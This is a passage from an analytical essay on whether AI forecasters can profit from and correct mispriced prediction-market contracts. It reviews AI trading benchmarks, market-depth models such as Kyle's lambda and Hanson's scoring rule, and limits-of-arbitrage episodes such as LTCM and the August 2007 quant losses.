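Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% on Kalshi in this test and gained 80% in Gu and colleagues' trial. The betting rule may explain part of the difference. Gu and colleagues also left out kinds of contracts that language models forecast badly, such as what a politician will say in a speech, and skipped contracts whose price had moved less than ten cents since the last trade. The two tests also ran in different months, with accounts of very different sizes, so it's hard to know which of these differences mattered.

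It is also unclear whether the six models were accurate. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, which both took part in Prediction Arena, were clearly less accurate than the market price in Gu and colleagues' data. A model that is less accurate than the price should lose money even if trading is free.

Trading also costs money. Zhang and colleagues note that the gap between the buying and selling price is often two to five cents. A buyer who accepts an existing offer at 50 cents then pays Kalshi a fee of 1.75 cents, according to the schedule used in *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026). If the gap is four cents, the buyer loses half of it plus the fee, or nearly four cents. That is more than half of the typical seven-cent mispricing that Bridgewater's results implied. Arora and Malpani replayed four Kalshi events with these costs. An agent running on GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, traded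 2,077 contracts and lost 2.77%, while an agent that traded 83 contracts at random lost 0.13%.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on snapshots of 38,666 Polymarket contracts, with the order books at the time. Five of the seven lost money, although all of them had high stated confidence.

The proportional rule can make such losses worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, simulated several ways of betting on Polymarket with the same set of AI forecasts. Equal stakes lost 10.7%, and stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price lost 55.5%. Their own system, which threw out doubtful forecasts and then staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, gained 15.9%. The test covered only 58 trades, and the forecaster had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than saying 50% every time, so the proportional rule was scaling up bets on inaccurate forecasts.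 Gu and colleagues found the same weakness in some of their models, whose bets won more than half the time when the forecast was close to the price but less than 30% of the time when it was 50 cents away. For the two models they class as conservative, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, the win rate stayed about the same as the gap grew. So betting more on bigger disagreements makes sense only for a forecaster whose big disagreements are about as reliable as its small ones.

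Accuracy can also be the wrong thing to measure. In *The Losing Winner* (2025), Jang, Kim and Zhang trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay about level the next day. The trained model was more accurate than the untrained version but earned less in simulated trading. Training gave the same reward for every correct label, however far the price moved. A trader who is right about nine days when Bitcoin rises 1% and wrong about one day when it falls 15% is 90% accurate but loses money.

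Joshua Della Vedova found a similar pattern among people in a February 2026 paper on who profits from prediction markets. As LeCompte explains in *Prediction Versus Execution*, the paper splits each trader's return into one part for picking the winning side and another for the price paid. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, the two skills were almost unrelated. The more accurate traders weren't more profitable, because they usually bought after the news had already moved the price. A trader who pays 95 cents for contracts that pay $1 and win 94% of the time loses an average of one cent per contract. The bots in the study acted more like *market makers*, who offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices, which doesn't require a better forecast than anyone else's.

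### Hedge funds that use AI

There is less evidence from ordinary financial markets, and the AI agents there haven't done well on their own. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), no agent trading shares had a statistically significant alpha, which is the part of a return that exposure to the market doesn't explain. A simple trend-following rule made more than any of them. The agents picked the right kind of news but traded on it too late. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two fleets of agents that traded real money in cryptocurrency markets, including 3,505 user-funded accounts. Neither fleet could predict the direction of prices, and one lost money.

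Professionals who use AI as a tool seem to do better. A 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues, cited in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% higher per year than funds that didn't. Abnormal returns are those beyond what a fund's risks would normally earn. The difference is large for an industry whose clients pay heavily for small advantages.

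A comparison between adopters and other funds can't by itself show that AI caused the difference in returns. Well-run funds with plenty of money for data and staff probably adopt new tools first, and they might have beaten the others anyway. The evidence would be stronger if the adopters' lead appeared only after they began using AI, or shrank whenever the tools went down. Even if AI did cause the gain, it may have come from faster reading and coding rather than better forecasts. In that case, we would learn little from it about whether a superhuman forecaster could beat the market.

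### Profit without a more accurate price

Traders who deal with an *automated market maker* earn money exactly to the extent that they improve the price. This is a program that always offers to trade, at a price that a formula raises after each purchase and lowers after each sale. A trader expects to earn the most by buying until the price equals their forecast. Gu and colleagues show that the divergence and the price impact then cancel out, leaving only the score gap. So traders make money on average if they move the price closer to the truth and lose money if they move it further away.

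Polymarket started out with an automated market maker, but it and Kalshi now use order books, where a trader can profit without correcting the price. Suppose a trader forecasts 90% when the price is 50 cents and the contract is worth 60, and offers are spread evenly between 50 and 90 cents. If the trader buys a few contracts, they make money and the price barely moves. If they trust their forecast and buy everything up to 90 cents, they pay about 70 cents on average and lose ten cents per contract. Their buying also moves the price from ten cents too low to 30 cents too high.

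Gu and colleagues' agent made one of its best trades on a Kalshi contract about whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on April 1, 2026. The government had announced a huge release of oil, and YES had fallen to 12 cents. The model worked out that the next official figure would come too early to include the release. The agent bought 81 contracts for less than $10, and the next day the figure came out at 415.44 million. The price rose to 87 cents, and the agent sold for a profit of $60.75. The published figure corrected the price and would have done so without the agent's trade.

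Markets with only AI traders don't always reach the right price either. Galanis gave three AI agents different clues that together settled a yes/no question, and had them trade through an automated market maker. On the easier puzzles, the typical final price implied near certainty in the right answer. On the hardest, which required agents to work out what the others had inferred from each other's trades, the typical price was 50 cents, equivalent to a coin flip. Newer models did better on the easier puzzles but not on the hardest. More capable agents made more money, but an agent made less when the others in its market were more capable.

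## How much can a good forecaster earn, and correct, in a thin market?

Gu and colleagues' trading agent could hardly have made a thousand times as much with $200,000 as it did with $200, because other people weren't offering a thousand times as many contracts at the same prices. In a *thin* market, meaning one with little depth, a trader's own orders soon use up the mispriced contracts, and the profit may not cover the cost of finding them.

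### Why an informed trader stops early

The standard model of price impact comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. An insider knows what an asset is worth, and noise traders buy and sell it at random. Market makers take the other side of all these orders. They see only the total, so they can't tell how much of it came from the insider, and when there is more buying than selling they raise the price in case the insider is behind it:

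$$\text{price change} = \lambda \times \text{order size}$$

The order size is total buying minus total selling, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is how far each extra contract moves the price. A deep market has a small $\lambda$. $\lambda$ increases with how much the insider is likely to know and decreases with the number of noise traders. Kyle's insider could be a trader with no secret information who analyzes public documents better than everyone else, so the model also fits an AI forecaster.

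Suppose every 100 contracts move the price of the EU contract by one cent. Raising the price from 40 cents to the correct 50 would take 1,000 contracts. But in Kyle's model all the orders in a round trade at the same price, so a trader who bought 1,000 would pay 50 cents each for contracts worth 50 cents and earn nothing. The most profitable order is 500 contracts. The price goes to 45 cents, the trader makes five cents on each contract, or $25, and half of the mispricing remains.

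On an order book, a buyer pays each seller's asking price, so in the first section's example it made sense to buy everything below 50 cents. But if new sellers keep turning up at around 40 cents, a patient buyer gets more contracts at a low price than one who pushes the price to 50 cents on the first day. In the version of Kyle's model with many rounds, the insider also trades patiently, hiding trades among those of the noise traders, and the price reaches the true value only as trading ends.

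Competition speeds up the correction. If $n$ traders have the same forecast and $\lambda$ stays the same, the price moves $n/(n+1)$ of the way to that forecast. Two forecasters take the EU contract to 46.7 cents and earn $11.11 each, while nine take it to 49 cents and earn $1 each. If a forecast costs $8, only two forecasters can profit, since a third would cut everyone's earnings to $6.25. If it costs ten cents, thirty can profit, and the price gets to 49.7 cents.

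*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) adapted Kyle's $\lambda$, a measure of price impact, to 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Informed traders moved prices more in single-name markets than in broad-based ones. Market makers would normally protect themselves by charging a much wider spread between their buying and selling prices. In single-name markets the spread was only modestly wider, but market makers still earned twice as much per contract, because other traders bet too much on YES in markets that mostly resolve NO. In effect, careless bettors pay for the depth that good forecasters use. If AI forecasters won all of those bettors' money, some of that depth would probably disappear.

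### What a correction pays

An automated market maker is easier to do sums with than an order book, because a formula fixes its depth. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed such market makers partly to solve the problem of thin markets, where a buyer may find no seller. The best-known version is the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. If traders hold $x$ YES contracts and $y$ NO contracts, the price of YES is

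$$p = \frac{e^{x/b}}{e^{x/b}+e^{y/b}}$$

The number $b$ sets the depth, and doubling it doubles the number of contracts it takes to move the price by a given amount. Going from a price $p$ up to the best forecast $q$ takes

$$b\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]\text{ contracts, at a total cost of } b\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

With $b = 100$, a trader who moves the EU contract from 40 to 50 cents buys 40.5 contracts for $18.23. The trader makes $22.31 if the country joins and loses the $18.23 if it doesn't. If the chance of joining is 50%, the average profit is $2.04.

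For the general case, subtract the cost from the payout. The trader makes $b\ln(q/p)$ if the event happens and $b\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$, a negative number, if it doesn't. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

$$\text{expected profit} = b\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right]$$

The part in brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. Near 50 cents it is roughly $2(q-p)^2$, so a mispricing half as large is worth a quarter as much. The trader's wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so even someone with $2 million can't get more than $2.04 out of this correction.

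Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July 2026 a single forecast from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, took five minutes and cost $8. Anyone who bought one to trade the market above would lose about $6 on average. Before fees, the trade covers the cost of the forecast only if $b$ is more than about 392, which is like having roughly 160 contracts on offer between 40 and 50 cents on an order book. In a thinner market, the price can stay at 40 cents even though a superhuman forecaster would say 50%, because nobody can profit from correcting it after costs.

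The trader pays $8 for each forecast, whether or not the contract is mispriced. If only one contract in four is ten cents off, and the trader has to research all four to find it, $b$ has to be about 1,570 for the trader to break even. At $8 per forecast, Gu and colleagues' agent would have spent $12,840 to make $160.67.

A person costs much more, though. Someone who needs three hours for a question, and could earn $50 an hour elsewhere, profits from a ten-cent mispricing only when $b$ is above 7,300.

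### What thin markets look like

Roughly 90% of the trading on Kalshi is sports betting. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), the head of FutureSearch picked out 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, nearly all from 2024 onward, that might inform somebody's decisions. The median contract on a risk, such as a military strike or a measles outbreak, had $82,000 of trading over its life. For contracts that help people interpret the news, such as those on the chance of a recession, the median had fallen to $13,000 by the end of 2025. Kalshi's weekly COVID contracts in 2021 averaged $8,000. One on German case numbers was priced at 3% a week before the Omicron wave hit, and it paid out.

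These figures are total trading, which is a poor guide to how much is on offer at any one moment. Even some NBA games have shallow order books. But total trading does limit what a forecaster can earn. Suppose a trader takes part in a tenth of the trading on a $13,000 contract and makes five cents per dollar. The trader earns $65, which pays for eight forecasts, or one about every six weeks if the contract runs for a year.

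In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested how long wrong prices last in thin markets by moving some prices themselves. They randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money platform, to three groups. In one group they bought YES until the price had risen five points, in another they bought NO until it had fallen five points, and in the third they did nothing. The bets contained no information, so an efficient market should have reversed the price changes quickly.

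The gap between the first two groups started at ten points and was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. About half of the gap closed within a week in markets where people had traded during the previous day, but only 19% closed in the others.

Correcting these errors would have earned very little money. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets where moving the price would cost more than 200 of Manifold's play dollars, worth about $2. Under Manifold's pricing formula, a trader who was sure that the old price was right, and moved the price all the way back, would have made at most about ten cents on average, and could only have given it to charity. I don't find it surprising that many people left the prices alone.

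Traders may also have treated the new price as information. Rasooly and Rozzi checked this by comparing questions that were also on Metaculus, where traders could find a second opinion, with those that were not. In a week, 47% of the gap closed on the Metaculus questions and 23% on the others. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096), but it is plausible, and a cheap AI forecast would give traders a second opinion on every question.

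They repeated the experiment with real money in 110 markets, moving each price by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again returned only partway during the week. A trader who reversed the average bet would have earned about 60 cents.

Rasooly and Rozzi expect that an error of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because correcting it takes more money than cautious traders want to risk. I doubt this, since the reward grows along with the cost. A five-point error that cost somebody $200,000 to create could be worth nearly $10,000 to a trader with the money to correct it, and it's hard to imagine that nobody would spend $8 to check. The economist Colin Camerer once placed bets on random horses at racetracks, where bettors have a lot more at stake, and cancelled them before the race. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within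 about 20 minutes.

### A few people do most of the correcting

If correcting a price takes a trader who knows better and is willing to trade, it matters how many such traders there are. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) looked for these traders on Almanis, a prediction market that ran from 2015 to 2017, used a logarithmic scoring rule and awarded real prizes. The price at which a trader stops buying is a clue to the trader's forecast. If the price later falls below that level, a trader who trusts their own forecast should buy again, and if it rises above, they should sell. The paper tested each trader in each market for this pattern.

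On average, only three people in a market, or 7.3% of its traders, showed it. Their trades moved prices toward the eventual outcome. Everyone else's trades, taken together, moved prices slightly away from it, and their bigger trades did so more. Markets with at least two of the informed traders had better prices than markets with one or none, and about one market in seven had none. In the 2024 journal version, Bossaerts and colleagues add that these traders, unlike the others, earned more than the minimum an informed trader should expect.

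The method can only detect people who traded at least three times. It misses anyone who corrected a price once and left, as a good forecaster probably would in a very thin market, so the true share may be higher than 7.3%. But a newer study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues, found something similar. According to The Jerusalem Post, about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer.

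The informed traders on Almanis weren't informed about every topic, either. The one who most often showed the pattern of informed trading did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others. This is unsurprising, since hardly anyone knows about both epidemics and payroll statistics. An AI forecaster might be the informed trader in markets that have none, if it can cover its costs there.

### Thirty-five dollars

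Theo Summer, who went on to co-found Preseen, told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Preseen's lead investor puts the figure at "roughly $1.9 million" (Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*). Either figure would require the money to double about every two weeks.

Alexander asked whether he could do it again, which would have made him one of the richest people in the world. Summer said no. By his account, there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. This fits the formula. A trader with $35 can keep multiplying the money because almost any market is deep enough, but at $1.9 million, profit depends on how many mispriced contracts are for sale. A strategy's *capacity* is the most money it can use before price impact removes its profit.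 Limited capacity is also why the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies keeps its Medallion fund small.

The story is an anecdote from people with a company to promote, and Agarwal gives a total but no list of trades. There is also a selection problem, because bots that lose their money don't get presented at conferences. Someone making fair bets without any skill has at most a 1 in 54,000 chance of turning $35 into $1.9 million, but if a few hundred thousand people had gambled that aggressively, a few of them would probably have done it by luck.

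Still, I think skill is the more likely explanation. Preseen's bot finished first of 164 in a FutureEval tournament last fall and third of 1,283 in the spring Metaculus Cup, and Metaculus kept the scores. Those results don't confirm the dollar figure, but they make it much easier to believe.

It's harder to know whether the trading made Kalshi's prices more accurate. Asterisk found that potentially useful contracts became more accurate until early 2025 but hadn't improved further by March 2026. Perhaps most of the easy profits were in other contracts, or new bettors made mistakes as fast as the bots corrected old ones.

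### If forecasts get cheaper

An obvious objection is that the $8 price is temporary. The table gives the smallest $b$ at which research pays for itself when the best forecast is 50% and the market price is too low.

| Mispricing | Forecast costs $8 | Forecast costs $1 | Forecast costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 392 | 49 | 5 |
| 5 cents | 1,590 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 cents | 10,000 | 1,250 | 125 |
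| 1 cent | 40,000 | 5,000 | 500 |

At ten cents per forecast, traders could afford to correct large errors in almost any market, including neglected contracts that no human would spend an evening on. But at a given market depth, correcting an error a tenth as large is worthwhile only if the forecast costs a hundredth as much.

Speed also helps. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a person may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to model it, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price is right. An AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

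However, cheaper research doesn't lower the exchange's fees, and Kalshi's are high enough to rule out correcting the one-cent errors in the table. A forecaster also needs someone to trade with. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) describes Kalshi's recently published documentation for markets on request, in which a user could ask for a contract on, say, the weather at a particular place and time, and market makers would quote a price.

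AI forecasters could make such quotes cheap enough to offer on thousands of tiny questions. But a market maker should be wary of a stranger who wants to bet on whether a particular concert will be canceled, because the stranger may work for the band. In Kyle's terms, there are no noise traders for an informed trader to hide among, so a sensible market maker quotes a bad price or none.

### Paying for depth

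Somebody who wants an accurate price could also pay for the market's depth. The sponsor of a logarithmic scoring rule does this by funding a market maker that loses money on average to anyone who improves the price. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that a group of forecasters costs the sponsor no more than a single one. If a market opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most $b\ln 2$, or about 69% of the depth parameter $b$, however many people trade.

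With $b$ at 392, the sponsor would risk $272 per contract, or under $2 million for all 6,797 of Asterisk's contracts. That is small next to the billions that people bet on these exchanges every month. With this subsidy, one $8 forecast would pay for itself on any contract with a ten-cent error. For the same forecast to pay for itself on a one-cent error, the sponsor would have to risk about $27,700 per contract, or $188 million in all.

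*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that logarithmic scoring rules were more accurate than ordinary markets, where people can trade only with each other, especially on questions that attracted little activity.

Most of the subsidy doesn't go to forecasters, though. Suppose the EU contract opens at 40 cents with $b$ at 392 and is worth 50 cents. A forecaster who moves it to 50 earns $8 on average. The sponsor then pays another $272 to whoever moves the price from 50 cents to zero or a dollar. If the answer arrives as a headline, that money goes to the first traders to read it. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes $b$ as the price the sponsor pays for information. It suggests lowering $b$ once key facts are public, which would reduce the waste if the sponsor could anticipate the headline.

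The same post notes that the sponsor pays for the information while everybody else reads it for free, so sponsors will probably buy too little of it. A sponsor who needs only a probability could buy the $8 forecast instead of running a market, but would give up the competition between traders. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that someone who runs a market doesn't need to know which traders are informed, because the informed ones make money by correcting the others. That would help a sponsor with ten conflicting AI forecasts and no track record to choose between them.

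## Can a trader with a correct forecast be forced out before the price corrects?

A trader who buys the EU contract at 40 cents, when it is worth 50, has made a good trade, but the price can still drop to 20 cents next month. If a lender or client then wants money back and the trader has to sell, the trader loses half the investment. Traders who know this can happen buy less, so the risk affects prices even when no one is forced to sell.

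### Noise as a source of risk

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) named this danger *noise-trader risk*, the risk that noise traders who have pushed a price away from its value will push it further before it returns. The paper's model removes the separate risk that the forecast of the value is wrong. In the model, a bond and a share pay the same fixed dividend forever, and everybody knows it. The bond always costs $1 because anyone can exchange a dollar for a bond or a bond for a dollar. The share should also cost $1, but its supply is fixed, so its price depends on what people will pay.

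Some of those people are noise traders, whose estimate of next period's price is off by a random amount. The others are rational, but they hold the share for one period and then have to sell it to whoever comes next. If the noise traders are neither optimistic nor pessimistic on average, the average price of the share is

$$\bar p = 1 - \frac{2\gamma\mu^2\sigma^2}{r(1+r)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the proportion of noise traders, $\sigma$ is the typical size of their error, $r$ is the dividend and $\gamma$ measures how much people dislike risk. Suppose half the traders are noise traders, their typical error is 0.1, the dividend is 5 cents and $\gamma$ is 1. The price then averages 91 cents and is typically about 5 cents above or below that. Every rational trader knows that the share is as good as the bond. They still won't pay $1 for it, because next period's buyers may be gloomier. A better forecast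 of the dividend wouldn't help, since nobody was in doubt about the dividend.

The result depends on the rational traders' short horizon. De Long and colleagues show that the risk shrinks as the horizon gets longer, because a patient trader can wait for the mispricing to fade. If the share paid a known amount on a known final date, rational traders would bet as much as they could against any mispricing just before that date. Many professionals have short horizons because clients or bosses review their results every few months.

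The model also weakens Friedman's argument that bad traders go broke. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of the share than rational traders do, so they collect more of the extra return that their own unpredictability creates and can earn more on average. De Long and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because the high average may come from a few noise traders who get very rich while most end up poor.

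### When clients withdraw their money

Shleifer and Vishny explain in their model why a professional's horizon can be short even when the trade is certain to pay off. An asset is worth $V$, and investment funds know this but their clients don't. There are three dates. At date 3, everybody learns the value and the price equals $V$. At dates 1 and 2, noise traders undervalue the asset by $S_1$ and $S_2$. There is one unit of the asset for sale, and every dollar that the funds invest raises its price by a dollar:

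$$p_1 = V - S_1 + D_1 \qquad\qquad p_2 = V - S_2 + F_2$$

$D_1$ is what the funds invest at date 1, out of a total of $F_1$. If the asset is still underpriced at date 2, they invest everything they have left, $F_2$, because the price is sure to rise to $V$. How much they have left depends on how the price has moved:

$$F_2 = F_1 - a\,D_1\left(1-\frac{p_2}{p_1}\right)$$

The part in brackets is the percentage loss on the asset. If $a$ is 1, the funds shrink only by the amount they lost. If $a$ is 1.2, clients also withdraw 20 cents for every dollar lost.

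In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, $V$ is 1, the funds start with 0.20, $a$ is 1.2, and the noise traders' error is 0.3 at date 1. If the funds invest everything at once, the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. The noise traders' error then grows to 0.4. Solving the equations for $p_2$ and $F_2$ gives a price of 0.764 and funds of 0.164. The noise traders' error grows by only 10 cents, but the mispricing grows from 10 cents to almost 24. The funds' forecast of $V$ is right throughout, but they have 18% less money to correct the larger mispricing.

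Withdrawals do little of the damage in this example. If the funds could have topped themselves up to 0.20, the price would have been 0.80. Their losses alone would have lowered it to 0.771, and the withdrawals account for less than a cent more. More nervous clients make a bigger difference:

| $a$ | Clients withdraw, per dollar lost | Price at date 2 | Funds' money at date 2 | Share of holdings sold |
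|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.771 | 0.171 | none |
| 1.2 | 20 cents | 0.764 | 0.164 | 4% |
| 2 | $1 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 25% |
| 3 | $2 | 0.600 | 0 | all |

When clients withdraw $2 for every dollar lost, the funds have to sell everything one date before the price rises from 0.60 to 1.

Clients can reasonably withdraw money after a loss, because they can't tell whether it came from bad luck, growing pessimism among noise traders or an incompetent manager. For example, Shleifer and Vishny note that buying shares that are cheap relative to their companies' assets had beaten the S&P 500 index in only about 60% of one-year periods, although it did much better over five years. If clients knew that a manager was skilled, a loss caused by noise traders would make them expect higher future returns. An AI forecaster with thousands of resolved forecasts on record could reduce clients' doubt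 and so lower $a$. A fund that had just started using one would have no such record, and Shleifer and Vishny expect young funds to suffer the most from withdrawals.

"The Limits of Arbitrage" argues that traders may sell before the price corrects even if clients are slow to leave or the fund forbids quick withdrawals. Lenders can demand repayment immediately, and a nervous boss can order a trader to sell. Managers may also sell early to avoid a bigger loss that would drive clients away. Something like this happened to US bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Fund managers who specialized in cheap shares bought them as they fell, lost most of their clients' money when they kept falling, and had to sell. The shares did very well afterward.

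The funds still improve prices in the example. Without them, the price would have been 0.70 at date 1 and 0.60 at date 2. Emmons and Schmid (2002), in *Asset Mispricing, Arbitrage, and Volatility*, used a version of the model with more realistic fees and also found that arbitrageurs who are short of money still reduce mispricing and volatility during a crisis.

### When lenders want more collateral

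Most arbitrage funds also use borrowed money, and lenders can react faster than clients. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, describe two feedback loops that can follow a loss. In a *loss spiral*, traders who have lost money sell some of their holdings, which lowers the price and causes more losses. In a *margin spiral*, the falling price leads lenders to demand a larger deposit for each position, so traders have to sell even if they haven't lost anything.

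Higher margins can greatly reduce the position a trader can hold. When the US stock market crashed in October 1987, the margin on one kind of futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A fund with $3 million could hold 600 contracts at the old margin but only 200 at the new one.

Lenders ask for larger deposits, or margins, in a crash because most of them look at recent price movements rather than at value. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's examples, a lender wants a deposit that will cover the loss in 99% of cases. A share has been trading at $130 and is now worth $120, but a rush of sellers could push the price down to $94. A lender who sees only the price would take the $36 drop from $130 as a sign that the share is risky and ask for a deposit of about $48 per share.

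Suppose the lender knows that the share is worth $120 and will soon trade there. The formula for informed lenders then gives a deposit of only about $4 per share, because the expected $26 recovery protects the lender against further bad news. A trader with $900 could buy more than 200 shares instead of 18, more than enough to absorb all the selling.

So AI forecasters might do more for efficiency by advising lenders than by trading. But the lender in this example has to know both what the share is worth and when its price will recover, and the timing is much harder to forecast. Brunnermeier and Pedersen mention an earlier version of their model in which the recovery could come at any time, and the protection disappeared in that version.

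The spirals can also make the price jump. With $900, the traders in the example can hold the price at $120, though a price of around $94 would also be stable. If they lose $150 on unrelated business, they can no longer afford the deposits at that price, and the only possible price is far below $120. Sensible traders therefore keep a safety buffer, which protects them but also means they bet less against mispricings on ordinary days.

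### Long-Term Capital Management

The best-known victim of such a spiral is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund founded in 1994 whose partners included the economist Myron Scholes. It often bet that the gap between the prices of two similar assets would narrow. The fund returned about 40% in 1995, about 40% in 1996 and just under 20% in 1997, all after fees, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by US regulators in the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. At the end of 1997 it gave $2.7 billion back to its investors and kept $4.8 billion, apparently without reducing its positions.

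On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold anything risky or hard to sell, which widened almost all the price gaps that LTCM had bet would narrow. The fund lost $1.8 billion in August, which left it with $2.3 billion of its own money and more than $125 billion of assets. A further loss of 2% on those assets would have wiped it out.

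By September 21, LTCM's main broker was asking for extra collateral, and other lenders and trading partners wanted to value its positions at what they would fetch in a hurried sale. LTCM couldn't sell much without moving prices against itself. On September 23, fourteen financial firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

This matches Brunnermeier and Pedersen's account well, but it's a poor example of a trader with a correct forecast being forced out. The report found that LTCM's models underestimated how large the shocks could be and how closely distant markets could move together. Both are forecasting errors, and a superhuman forecaster might not have made them. LTCM also chose how much to borrow. It returned $2.7 billion to investors, more than the $2.5 billion it lost in the first eight months of 1998. If it had kept that money and made the same trades,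 it would have finished August with about $5 billion.

### Four days in August 2007

The losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 are a cleaner test, because prices recovered within days. These funds use computer models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. They buy and short equal amounts, so gains and losses from movements of the whole market should cancel out.

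The funds keep their records secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, August 7, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. These were very large losses for a strategy whose daily return had typically varied by about half a percent in 2006. Nothing much happened to the broader market on Tuesday or Wednesday. On Friday the strategy gained 5.92%, ending the week down 0.43%.

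A fund trading with borrowed money would have recovered most of its losses on Friday only if it had kept its positions. Khandani and Lo describe arrangements under which $25 million could support $100 million of purchases and $100 million of short sales, which multiplies the simulated returns by four. Such a fund would have lost 25% by Thursday evening. Its total loss after Friday would have been 7% if it kept its positions, 16% if it halved them on Thursday, and 25% if it closed them.

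Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more big portfolios had to be sold quickly, perhaps to meet margin calls on credit investments. The sales pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and those funds then cut their own positions, which pushed prices further. They call this hypothesis tentative because the evidence is indirect. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011) provided better evidence from records of individual transactions. Its simulations pointed to a wave of selling that started when the market opened on Monday, August 6, and ended at about 1 p.m. Traders who usually stood ready to buy and sell withdrew from August 8, which helps explain why the worst losses came after that wave had ended.

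Competition had made the funds more fragile. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 (before trading costs, which would have been huge) and only 0.13% a day in the first eight months of 2007. Khandani and Lo argue that managers borrowed more to keep up the returns their investors expected. AI forecasters could have the same effect if they shrink mispricings, because each fund would have to borrow more to earn what it did before, and a smaller shock could then force it out.

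### Closing the winners

On October 10, 2025, some crypto exchanges forced out traders who were winning. Many crypto traders use *perpetual futures*, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and have no end date. They hold these contracts on margin, and when a trader's collateral runs out, the exchange sells the position to someone else. Coin prices collapsed that day after President Trump threatened China with an additional 100% tariff, and exchanges closed about $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, according to the data company CoinGlass.

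There were too few buyers for some of these positions. The losing traders could no longer pay the winners, so exchanges including Hyperliquid resorted to *auto-deleveraging*, which means closing profitable positions on the other side.

A trader who holds two positions that are supposed to offset each other has a serious problem if the exchange closes one of them. Suppose a trader thinks a coin's futures are slightly too expensive compared with the coin itself, so the trader buys $100,000 of the coin and sells the same amount of futures. The coin then falls by 40%, and the trader loses $40,000 on the coins and gains $40,000 on the futures. If the exchange closes the futures position now, the trader is left with $60,000 of coins and no protection. Another 25% drop would cost the trader $15,000, despite being right about the mispricing and having met every margin call.

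### Could a superhuman forecaster see it coming?

A forecaster that is better than any human at valuing assets might also be better at predicting noise traders, margin calls and other funds' troubles, and could keep enough cash to survive them. This is the best reply to the theory, and it is correct about survival. A fund that had predicted the events of August 2007 would have sold on Monday morning and bought everything back on Thursday.

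It is much less clear that prices would be more accurate. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, funds invest everything at date 1 only if they think the chance that pessimism will grow is below about 35%. If they think it's 50%, they hold some money back. If they were certain that the noise traders' error would grow to 0.4, then under the same equations they would invest 0.10 at date 1 and save the other 0.10 for date 2.

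| Funds' belief that pessimism will grow | Price at date 1 | Price at date 2, if it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 35% likely | 0.900 | 0.764 |
| 50% likely | 0.874 | 0.777 |
| Certain | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With perfect foresight the funds lose nothing at date 2 and nobody withdraws money. By date 3 they have made 25%, whereas funds that the noise took by surprise, together with their clients, have made about 10%. But the price is 20 cents too low at both dates. Without foresight it was 10 cents too low and then 24, a smaller error on average. The forecast moved the correction from date 1 to date 2 but couldn't enlarge it, because the funds still had only 0.20 to spend against errors of 0.3 and 0.4. More money would have closed the gap. (If the funds foresee that the pessimism will pass, they invest everything at date 1, just as funds without a forecast of the noise might have done.)

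It's also doubtful that anyone can predict much of the noise. AI systems may get very good at studying how crowds behave, but the trigger in August 2007 was probably one firm's private decision to sell, which only its lenders and managers could have known about. Forecasters can still prepare for the possibility of such events by borrowing less, but then they earn less on each dollar of their capital in ordinary times and do less to correct prices.

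### Riding a mispricing

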